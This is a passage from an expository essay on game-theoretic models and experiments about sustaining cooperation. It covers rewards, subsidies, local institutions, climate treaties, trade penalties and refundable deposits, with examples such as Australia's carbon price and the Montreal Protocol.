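The model also assumes that an institution with a budget already exists, and that a unit of money is equally effective as a reward or a fine. Rewards have an advantage in the model because a few cooperators can share a budget meant for a whole group. Most subsidies instead pay a fixed amount per household or per unit of electricity, in which case a fine of the same size is just as good at starting cooperation. A prize fund for the first few countries to meet a target would be closer to the model.

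### Who pays for the rewards

If no institution exists, the players have to fund the rewards themselves. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* points out that this seems only to replace the question of why people cooperate with the question of why they reward others. Everyone would rather let others fund the rewards, which is second-order free riding again.

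Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, found a case in which second-order free riding does no harm. Their population contains defectors, ordinary cooperators and rewarders, who contribute to the shared good and also pay into a reward fund. The fund is multiplied and split equally among everyone who contributed to the shared good, including the ordinary cooperators, who paid nothing into the fund.

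In their example, groups of five need three contributors, and a rewarder pays 0.1 to the shared good and 0.1 to the fund, which grows by a factor of 2.5. A lone rewarder among defectors receives the whole fund, 0.25, after paying 0.2, so it ends up 0.05 ahead. Universal defection is therefore unstable, and rewarders spread.

Ordinary cooperators then do better than rewarders. When a group of defectors includes one rewarder and one cooperator, both receive 0.125 from the fund, but the rewarder has spent 0.2 and the cooperator only 0.1. Cooperators replace rewarders and the fund disappears. If the risk of failure is above about 27%, this game has a cooperative equilibrium without rewards, and the population settles there. If the risk is lower, defectors replace the cooperators, rewarders spread among the defectors, and the cycle repeats.

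The first step depends heavily on how much the fund grows. If the fund paid out only what it took in, a lone rewarder would get back the 0.1 it had paid in and still lose the 0.1 it had contributed to the shared good. With these payments, the growth factor has to be above 2, so the first rewarder needs an investment that more than doubles its money and is open only to contributors. A farming cooperative, for instance, could lend its machinery only to members who helped repair the irrigation canal. But people facing universal defection can't assume they have such an investment, and a government or a foundation might have to create one by matching payments into the fund.

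### What rewards do in the laboratory

In most experiments with rewards, an experimenter or a leader hands them out, but players can also reward each other. Sefton, Shupp and Walker, in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (2007), had 144 students play in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. In each of the last ten rounds, every player in the incentive treatments received six extra tokens. Depending on the treatment, they could keep these tokens or use them to reward other members, to punish them, or both. A kept token was worth 10 cents. Spending it raised or lowered another player's earnings by 10 cents, so a reward was a transfer between players.

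Contributions in the reward groups stayed well above those in the groups without incentives for a while, but they fell sharply from round 17, and by round 20 they were lower than in the groups that had never had rewards. Players had spent 41% of their extra tokens on rewards in the first of the ten rounds and 3% in the last. Spending on punishment also fell, from 31% to 16%, but contributions in the punishment groups held up. Groups that could both reward and punish contributed and earned the most.

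A player who received a reward of one token contributed about one token more in the next round, while a fine of one token raised the next contribution by only a tenth of a token. But players have to keep giving rewards to have an effect, whereas a threat of punishment can work without anyone carrying it out. Rewards were also poorly targeted, since the most generous contributors received no more than those just above the average.

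Rewards worked better in *Positive interactions promote public cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), in which 192 people played 50 rounds in fixed groups of four. Rewards kept contributions as high as punishment did and produced higher total earnings. Rewarding became more common over time. When players could use both, groups that more often rewarded good contributors contributed more and earned more, while punishing low contributors had no effect on contributions.

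Several features of the experiments could explain the difference. In the experiment by Rand and colleagues, players could recognise one another from round to round and so return a favour to the person who had done it, whereas Sefton and colleagues shuffled identities every round. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, rewards also created new income instead of only moving it between players, and nobody knew which round would be the last. Because all of these features changed at once, we can't tell from the comparison which one mattered most.

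*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from experiments with incentives. Rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and punishment raised it by 0.70, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard deviation here measures how much cooperation varies between players or groups.

| | Rewards | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.51 | 0.70 |
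| One-shot games | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Repeated games | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Giver pays for the incentive | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Incentive costs the giver nothing | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The effect of rewards in one-shot games was not clearly different from zero. Incentives worked better when the giver had to pay for them. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this because a costly incentive shows that the giver wants the group to do well. The replicator equation does not capture this effect, because it considers only the size of the reward. There is also less evidence on rewards, which account for 33 of the 187 results.

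More recent work hasn't settled which incentive is better. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, drew on six decades of experiments and found that sanctions (including rewards) and communication raised cooperation the most. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* reports that some studies favour punishment and others rewards. The answer may depend on whether people can leave. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, found that punishment had the stronger effect by itself, but rewards did when participation was voluntary.

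Public recognition can serve as a reward in place of money. Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues (2011), in *Shame and honour drive cooperation*, told groups of six that the two most generous players would have their identities revealed to the group after ten rounds. Donations were about 50% higher than without this promise. Threatening to reveal the two least generous players worked about as well. Honouring contributors is an attractive option for someone with no budget, although it depends on people caring what the group thinks of them.

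These results don't contradict the theory that rewards are better at starting cooperation, because players in the experiment by Sefton and colleagues contributed 53% of their tokens in the first round, and the model by Chen and colleagues gives rewards and fines equal strength at about half cooperation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, contrary to their prediction, experiments have found punishment better at preventing complete free riding. But the players in those experiments chose whom to reward and could stop paying, while the institution in the model always spends its budget.

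### When a subsidy can end

A temporary subsidy has a lasting effect only if the unsubsidized game has a cooperative equilibrium and the population has passed that game's tipping point by the time the subsidy ends. The collective-risk example meets the first condition at a risk of 0.5, where the tipping point is 20%, but not at 0.25.

| Share of cooperators when the subsidy ends | Final share at risk 0.5 | Final share at risk 0.25 |
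|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 63% | 0% |
| 95% | 63% | 0% |

In the linear game there is no cooperative equilibrium to reach, so cooperation always collapses after the subsidy ends.

The last row of the table shows what happens when a generous subsidy ends after bringing cooperation to 95%. Cooperation falls at both risks, because most groups have more contributors than they need, and at first it falls almost equally fast. At a risk of 0.5 the fall slows and stops at 63%, while at 0.25 it continues to zero. An observer who looked only at the first months might conclude that the withdrawal had failed in both populations, and bring back a subsidy that the population at a risk of 0.5 didn't need.

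Cutting the subsidy in small steps is a better test, but one cut too many can end cooperation, and undoing that cut may not restore it. At a risk of 0.25, a cut from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers cooperation from 63% to 49%. A further cut to 0.01 ends it, because the cooperative equilibrium disappears. Going back to 0.02 would restore cooperation only if more than 32% of people were still contributing. If just over 20% were, the subsidy would have to return to 0.05, and if almost nobody was, it would have to exceed 0.1, as at the start. A government that phases out a subsidy should therefore be ready to reverse a cut quickly.

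A larger subsidy can also cost less in total. Suppose the risk is 0.5 and the government subsidizes cooperators until their share of the population rises from 1% to 20%. If the share follows the replicator equation, a subsidy of 0.11 costs a total of about 0.69 per member of the population, and a subsidy of 0.2 costs about 0.31. With the smaller subsidy, the first cooperators earn only slightly more than defectors, so their share grows very slowly and the government pays them for much longer.

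The subsidy should continue a little beyond the tipping point, because the estimate of that point will be uncertain and cooperation spreads slowly just above it. In a small population, a few chance defections could also push the share of cooperators back below it.

### Experiments that took incentives away

In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, members of some groups could punish each other in the first six rounds but not in the last six. Contributions dropped as soon as punishment ended and kept falling. The theory predicts this decline because the game was linear, even though contributions were high when punishment ended.

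Removing an incentive can also leave cooperation lower than if the incentive had never existed. In 2006, Mulder and colleagues reported experiments in which they removed a sanction for defecting. Players who had faced the sanction then trusted their group members less than players who had never had one, and they also cooperated less if trust had been high to begin with. People may take a sanction as a sign that others cooperate only because they have to.

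In the best-known field example, some day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that lateness increased at these centres and stayed high after the fine ended. Balliet and colleagues cite this study for the idea that an incentive can turn an ethical decision into a business one. They also cite a 1999 review by Edward Deci and others as evidence that a reward can weaken people's own motivation, so that they do less after it ends.

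*Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Wardil, Silva and da Silva, 2019) examines people who had cooperated in a setting with high returns and then faced a social dilemma. Its title suggests that the earlier experience may make them cooperate less.

A loss of motivation would raise the cost c that people feel when they contribute. This matters most when the cooperative equilibrium is fragile. In the collective-risk example with a risk of 0.3, cooperation can last at a cost of 0.1, but a rise to 0.104 would eliminate the equilibrium. At a risk of 0.5, the cost could rise to 0.17 before the equilibrium disappeared.

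None of these experiments tests the theory's prediction that cooperation can continue after incentives end, because that requires a game with a cooperative equilibrium. A direct test would subsidise contributions in a collective-risk game for several rounds, reshuffle the groups each round so that players could learn from a wider population, and then end the subsidy at different levels of cooperation. If the theory is right, cooperation should survive in some of these populations and collapse in others.

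### Australia's repealed carbon price

Australia charged large emitters A$23 per tonne of carbon dioxide from July 2012, raised the charge slightly the following year, and abolished it in July 2014. Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo estimated in 2014 that the charge had cut emissions from the main electricity market by 11 to 17 million tonnes over the two years, or about 3% to 6% a year. Emissions from that market rose again in the year after the repeal.

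This is what the model predicts, because the power companies had no cooperative equilibrium to settle into once the price had gone.

The rise after the repeal probably overstates the effect of the price. Hydroelectric companies had run down their reservoirs while the price made their electricity more valuable, so they had less water afterwards. The cuts during the two years may also understate what a lasting price would do. Before the price took effect, the opposition had promised to repeal it, so companies had little reason to make investments that would pay off only if it survived.

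The repeal came when it did because a new government had promised it to voters, regardless of whether emission cuts could continue on their own. Anyone planning a temporary incentive should allow for an early end for political reasons, and try to make changes that would survive its removal.

### Subsidies that lowered the cost for good

Subsidies for solar power were more successful because they helped make it cheaper. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Demand from Germany and other countries with similar schemes encouraged manufacturers to build larger factories and improve their methods. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023.

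In the collective-risk example at a risk of 0.25, cooperation collapses when a subsidy ends if the cost is still 0.1. But if the subsidy has helped to bring the cost below 0.0864, there is a cooperative equilibrium without it. At a cost of 0.05, a population with 63% cooperators would stay at that level without a subsidy. The cost also falls in the model in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, but it rises again if people stop cooperating. By contrast, solar panel manufacturers would still know how to make panels cheaply, so a fall in cooperation should reverse much less of the cost reduction.

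Universal defection would become unstable only if contributors gained privately, as a household does when its solar panels save more on electricity bills than they cost.

Spain ended support for new solar plants in 2012, when solar power was still expensive, and construction almost stopped for several years. In 2019, when solar power was much cheaper, Spain installed a record amount, mostly with little or no subsidy. This is only one country, and financing conditions had also improved since the euro crisis, but the sequence fits the idea that investment continues without a subsidy only if the unsubsidized cost is low enough.

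A country that pays for cheaper technology also contributes to a shared good. German electricity customers paid for much of the early demand for solar panels, while buyers everywhere benefited from the lower prices, so governments have a reason to wait for others to go first. The approach also works only where more production makes the technology cheaper. A subsidy for leaving a forest standing may have to continue as long as the land would earn more as a farm.

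## Starting cooperation in a smaller group

Often nobody has the authority to fine defectors or the budget to reward cooperators across a whole population. A few people may still be able to start cooperating among themselves, and whether they gain depends on whom they interact with.

Suppose a county has 1,000 gravel roads with six households each, and 12 of the 6,000 households (0.2%) are willing to pay $100 for repairs to their road. Each payment is worth $50 to every household on that road. If the 12 live on different roads, each loses $50. If they are all the households on two roads, each gains $200, while everyone else in the county gains nothing.

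### When cooperators meet each other

The stability test assumed that chance sorts people into groups. Suppose instead that each of a player's companions shares the player's strategy with an extra probability F, and is otherwise a random member of the population. A cooperator's companion then cooperates with probability F + (1 − F)x, and a defector's companion with probability (1 − F)x. The difference is F, whatever the value of x. On average a cooperator therefore has (N − 1)F more cooperating companions than a defector, and each of them adds mc/N to the cooperator's payoff. In the linear game this gives

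f_C − f_D = c[(m/N)(1 + (N − 1)F) − 1]

Cooperators gain when (m/N)(1 + (N − 1)F) exceeds 1. With N = 6 and m = 3, F must exceed 0.2. At exactly 0.2, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating companion than a defector has. The cooperator's own contribution and that companion's, at 10 tokens each, together return 10 tokens to each member, which equals what the cooperator contributed.

The condition does not depend on x, so there is no tipping point. Cooperation can spread from a single cooperator if F is 0.21, but declines even from 90% if F is 0.19. Larger groups need a higher F, but never more than 1/m. With m = 3, groups of four need an F of 0.11 and groups of 24 need 0.30. Kinship alone is unlikely to produce an F that high. With the relatedness of 0.07 that Boyd et al. used for foraging bands, a group of six would need m above 4.4.

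Grouping can also make universal defection unstable in the collective-risk game. No level of risk can do this when groups form at random and need more than one cooperator. For example, if groups of six need three cooperators, with b = 1, c = 0.1 and a risk of one half, a rare cooperator's group succeeds when at least two of the other five members also cooperate. Cooperating is worth its cost if this happens more than 20% of the time, which it does if each of those five independently shares the cooperator's strategy with a probability above about 0.17.

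F is hard to keep high. On a road where all six households pay, any one of them would gain $50 by stopping, and if its neighbours copy it, nobody on the road pays. Sorting people once by their willingness to contribute is therefore not enough. Defectors have to keep ending up with other defectors, which can happen if cooperators are able to turn them away or leave.

### Small groups that police themselves

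A group can also deal with its own defectors by fining them. Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, compared local fines with global ones in a population of 100. Players met in groups of four, and three members had to contribute a tenth of their endowment to avert a loss. Some contributors, the punishers, also paid 0.03 toward an institution that took 0.3 from each defector. A local institution, which covered a single group, needed one punisher in that group, while a global institution, which covered the whole population, needed 25.

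| Risk of loss after failure | Groups reaching the target with a global institution | With local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.6% |

At a risk of 0.2, cooperation can't last without fines, because a contribution would have to be pivotal half the time to be worthwhile and is never pivotal more than 44% of the time. The first 24 supporters of a global institution pay for it without getting any defectors fined. A local punisher fines three defectors straight away, but at a loss, since contributing and punishing cost 0.13. In a large population of punishers and defectors, local punishers do better than defectors once they make up about 15%. In a population of 100, they can reach that share by chance.

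Second-order free riding weakens both kinds of institution once most people contribute. The global institution stops fining anyone when fewer than 25 punishers remain. Local institutions disappear from one group at a time, and under them the population settles with enough punishers to keep defectors out.

The comparison depends on requiring the same 25% at both scales. A global body that could start with five members would do better. Fines also cost very little to impose in the model, where a payment of 0.03 can take 0.9 from three defectors.

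Vasconcelos and colleagues cite the Western Climate Initiative, a carbon-market project that began with a few US states, and warn that groups become harder to coordinate as they grow. By the end of 2011, every US state except California had left the initiative. California linked its market with Quebec's in 2014, so a small coalition survived, but it had not grown steadily.

### Commons that their users govern

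The best evidence for local institutions comes from pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes many that users had managed for generations, along with several that failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them. This removes much of the second-order free riding, because the official profits from punishing violators.

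Such groups can keep outsiders off the resource, which the members of a climate agreement can't do. They also depend on the state not interfering with their rules. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) lists outside recognition of the users' right to organise among Ostrom's conditions. Berkes, in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, concluded from several decades of studies that neither local nor higher-level management works well by itself.

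In 2010, Devesh Rustagi and colleagues studied 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia to test whether the kind of people in a group matters. They used an experiment like Fischbacher and Gächter's to measure how many members were conditional cooperators. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol. Few studies link behaviour in a game to a real shared resource in this way. However, it is uncertain which caused which, since people in a well-run group have more reason to expect cooperation and so to answer as conditional cooperators.

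Studies of lasting commons mostly show how cooperation survives. Törbel's records don't tell us whether its pasture was ever at universal defection.

### Overlapping coalitions

If everyone who cooperates joins one big coalition and its members copy whoever in it earns more, the coalition collapses even when contributing is in each member's own interest. In a group of six with m = 7, contributors get back more than they put in, but a free rider in the same group still earns 10 tokens more than they do. Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues (2020), in *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods*, proved that a single coalition of imitators fails for any benefit function.

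Their remedy is to have many coalitions with overlapping members. People can then see that coalitions with more contributors do better, but they can't make this comparison when there is only one coalition. The model has 100 players, who can contribute to coalitions, free ride inside them or stay out. A setting controls how large coalitions grow, so when half the population has joined, there may be one coalition of 50 or many overlapping coalitions of about eight. With small overlapping coalitions, the population moved toward high membership and high cooperation, though cooperation occasionally collapsed and then recovered.

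But overlapping coalitions only help people notice a gain that already exists. In the linear game with m below N, a contributor loses no matter how much they know, so this method can't end universal defection there. The method works only if coalition members get enough back from their own contributions, for instance through cleaner local air or shared technology. In the main example, half of each coalition's benefit went only to its members.

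The model also assumes that all coalitions play the same game and that a player who cooperates in one cooperates in all of them. But a government can cooperate in a coalition on methane and free ride in another on coal. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether the result holds if the largest player free rides everywhere.

### Why voluntary treaties stay small or shallow

Countries can calculate what they would gain by leaving a coalition, so a treaty has to be stable against deliberate exit as well as imitation. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) sets out the standard model. Each country bears part of the damage from every tonne of carbon dioxide. A country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its own part of that damage, while a coalition sets a price equal to its members' combined part.

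Suppose there are ten identical countries, and a tonne of emissions does $5 of damage in each, or $50 worldwide. Each $5 added to a country's carbon price cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes a year. If a member leaves the coalition, it returns to a price of $5, and the others lower theirs by $5 because they no longer count its damage.

| Members | Carbon price | What a member saves by leaving ($ billion a year) | What it loses by leaving |
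|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | $15 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | $20 | 3.75 | 3 |
| 10 | $50 | 24.75 | 9 |

A coalition of two is stable, a third member is indifferent between staying and leaving, and coalitions of four or more fall apart. As the coalition grows, each member pays for deeper cuts, but if one leaves, the others still lower their carbon price by only $5. Nordhaus finds that the stable size is two or three regardless of the number of countries or the damage per tonne. Ten countries would form five pairs, each with a carbon price of $10, a fifth of the efficient level.

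The alternative is a shallow treaty, which all countries can join because it requires little more than they would do anyway. Nordhaus cites a review of treaties by the economist Scott Barrett, which found very few that raised countries' contributions to global public goods much above what they would have been without a treaty. The exceptions used penalties from outside the treaty itself, such as a loss of trade.

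### Contracts that need enough signatures

A minimum-participation clause makes a treaty binding only when enough countries have joined. On the gravel road, the households could sign a contract to pay $100 each if at least a set number sign. The gains from signing, when 0 to 5 others have signed, are:

- minimum of three: 0, 0, +50, −50, −50, −50
- minimum of six: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, +200

Nobody loses by signing too early, and the first nonzero number in each list is positive, so universal defection is unstable. The incentive to sign is very weak at first, as it was with refunds. With a minimum of six and 10% of households signing, the average gain is a fifth of a cent. A minimum of three also leaves a reason to free ride, and in a large population of such roads about 42% of households would end up signing and about half the roads would get repairs. With a minimum of six, no household can free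 ride, and each has a reason to sign if it expects the others to.

A requirement that all six households sign is not credible. If five sign and the sixth refuses, the five would each gain $150 by ignoring the clause and paying anyway. The sixth household knows this and can hold out. A minimum of three is credible, because if one of the three refuses, the other two would gain nothing by going ahead. With any higher minimum, one refusal would still leave at least three willing households, who would each gain $50 or more by going ahead, so a treaty with a credible minimum is again small.

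The collective-risk game is more favourable. If it takes three contributors to avert the disaster and fewer have no effect, two signatories have no reason to go ahead alone, so a minimum number of signatories equal to the target is credible.

### Pledges

Most climate pledges have neither a penalty nor a minimum. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested whether such pledges still help. They did this in the experiment where the computer made three poor players contribute and three rich players hold back at the start. In other groups, everyone began with equal contributions. All groups played for a €120 target at a 50% risk, and half of the groups of each kind could exchange pledges.

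| Start | Groups reaching the target without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Each comparison has only 20 groups, so chance could explain either one, but both differences are in the same direction. Players mostly kept their pledges. In the unequal groups, they pledged an average of €32.6 per group for the last three rounds and contributed €31.8. Early generosity from the rich players also mattered. They gave an average of €9.83 each in rounds 4 to 6 in successful groups and €6.67 in failing ones.

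In this game, a player gains by giving the fair share if the others do, and by giving nothing if they don't. After an equal start, a player keeps €20 if everyone pays and expects €17 if everyone stops. A pledge can help because players mainly need to know what to expect of each other. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 experiment, it no longer helped once the threshold was so uncertain that players gained by free riding.

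### Committed minorities

Some people contribute regardless of what others do, and a few of them might be enough to start a wider change. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues tested this with a social convention. Online groups of 20 to 30 people chose names for a face in a photograph, and pairs earned money when their choices matched. Once each group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. The new name usually replaced the old one when the newcomers made up more than about a quarter of the group, but not when they made up less.

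This is good evidence that a committed minority can push a population past a tipping point when people are choosing a convention. Once enough people use a new name, everyone else earns more by using it too. In the linear public goods game, defecting always earns more, so others have no reason to follow even a very large committed minority.

The collective-risk game lies between these cases. With a risk of one half and a tipping point of 20%, committed cooperators who made up slightly more than 20% of the population would draw in others until 63% contributed. If they made up only 10%, each would lose about 0.06 in every game and convert nobody. The newcomers in Centola's experiment were working for the researchers, so they lost nothing by being in the minority. People who keep contributing to a public good while others don't are likely to be rarer and to give up sooner.

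### Penalties on outsiders' trade

Nordhaus proposes a climate club, whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions. In one example, the agreed price is $25 a tonne, all other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join.

| | Yearly result for the US if it stays out ($ billion) | If it joins | Gain from joining |
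|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. If every region took part, a price of $25 would cut emissions by 18%, $50 would cut them by 36%, and $100 would cut them by 72%. But joining at $100 cost so much that most regions preferred to pay moderate tariffs, and even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in.

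In this model, universal defection is unstable because the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the club's only member, with a 2% tariff. Little of that gain would come from climate benefits. Most would come from the tariff itself, because a large importer that adds a small tariff forces foreign sellers to accept lower prices. The importer profits as long as other countries don't impose tariffs in return.

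Nordhaus assumes that they don't. He would change international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, object that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because countries keep their tariffs low mainly to avoid retaliation. In their model with retaliation, a lone member pays for the public good and also faces a tariff war with every other country, so universal defection is stable. If cooperation is possible at all, a country gains by joining only when the number of other members exceeds

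(N − 1)/2 + g/(2t)

where g is what a country saves by not contributing and t is what it loses in a tariff war with one partner. The tipping point is therefore always more than half of the other countries.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students in groups of five, who could vote to link trade to contributions. If any one player could impose the link, groups tried it readily but often failed to coordinate. Of the 19 groups that tried it when trade was worth a lot, 15 coordinated well. When trade was worth little, a player gained by contributing only if all four others contributed too. All 20 groups tried the link under those conditions, and fewer than half succeeded.

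Other groups had a minimum-participation rule. The link took effect only if the number of players who voted for it passed the tipping point, and those players then had to contribute for five rounds. Fewer groups tried it at first, but those that did almost always succeeded. With low gains from trade, 15 of 20 groups coordinated. The rule forced its supporters to contribute, so the useful finding is that people voted for it.

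The other main objection is legitimacy. A tariff on all of a country's exports because of its climate policy breaks current trade rules, and the burden would fall mostly on coal-heavy economies. Across 40 combinations of price and tariff, the European Union joined in 83% of cases, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. South Africa often ended up worse off than with no club. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries, but middle-income countries might still see the club as rich countries setting terms for everyone else.

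### The Montreal Protocol

The clearest success of a treaty with trade measures is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members, and took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg regard this as the combination their model recommends. They cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that adoption by some countries led others to adopt because of the trade restriction. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

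But the Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem than climate change. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the country far more than it cost even if nobody else acted, so one of the largest producers had no dilemma. A few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes. A fund also paid developing countries for the extra cost of switching. Because all these conditions were present, we can't tell how much the trade ban achieved by itself.

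### The EU's carbon border levy

Since January 2026, the European Union has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. They pay the price of a permit in the EU's own market for these emissions, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. The charge grows as European factories lose their free permits. For goods made as cleanly as the EU's benchmark, it applies to 2.5% of emissions in 2026 and will apply to all of them by 2034.

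For the goods it covers, the levy works like a fine from an outside authority. A government that charges its steel exporters the same price at home keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe, whether or not any other country does the same, so there is no tipping point for these goods. But a steel exporter that sends a fifth of its output to Europe faces the levy on only that fifth, and may be able to send its cleanest steel there and sell the rest elsewhere. Nordhaus rejected duties based on carbon content for this reason. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a duty would barely affect its coal plants.

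Other countries had begun to respond before the charges started. Turkey, which sells a large part of its exports to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 providing for a carbon market. China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. The United Kingdom planned its own border levy for 2027 and agreed to work toward linking its carbon market with the EU's. India objected repeatedly, and Russia opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization in May 2025.

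Turkey is the most plausible case of a country acting because of the levy. China had planned for years to add these industries, so the levy may have affected only the timing. The disputes are a mild form of the resistance that Barrett and Dannenberg expect, and a levy on more goods would probably provoke more of it.

### Refundable deposits

Members could also put up their own money as security. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli et al., 2026) studies games with a known last round, where cooperation between self-interested players normally breaks down. Everyone would defect in the last round, so players have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

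In the two-round version of the 10-token game, a deposit stops this. After everyone contributes in the first round, each player has 30 tokens and gives 6 of them to a neutral intermediary, who returns them after the second round unless that player has defected. A player who defects in the second round gains 5 tokens but loses the deposit of 6. A player who defects in the first round also gains 5, but the others then stop contributing, so the defector earns 10 in the second round instead of 30. Contributing is therefore the better choice in both rounds.

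Salizzoni and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In a prisoner's dilemma, the deposit must at least match what a player could gain by defecting in the last round. Players can build it up in small payments, which cost them less than a single payment at the start if they value money now more than money later. The group can also threaten only a partial collapse, in which some members keep contributing after a defection, but the deposits then have to be larger because a defector would still benefit from those contributions.

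Universal defection remains stable even with deposits, because a player who expects nobody else to contribute has no reason to pay one. Enough players would still need to start cooperating together, so a treaty might collect deposits only after a minimum number of countries had signed.

Salizzoni and colleagues ran no experiment, but there is some laboratory evidence on earlier schemes in which members pay a deposit when they ratify an agreement. Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* that such deposits can increase contributions to a public good even when they are too small to make defecting unprofitable, and suggest that the deposits helped players coordinate.

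Salizzoni and colleagues suggest using government bonds as deposits in climate agreements. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, whose target it was about to miss, and paid no penalty. Having billions of dollars in bonds at stake would have made it harder to leave, but also harder to sign. Countries would also have to agree on who holds the bonds, and trust that institution to keep them when a powerful member breaks the rules.
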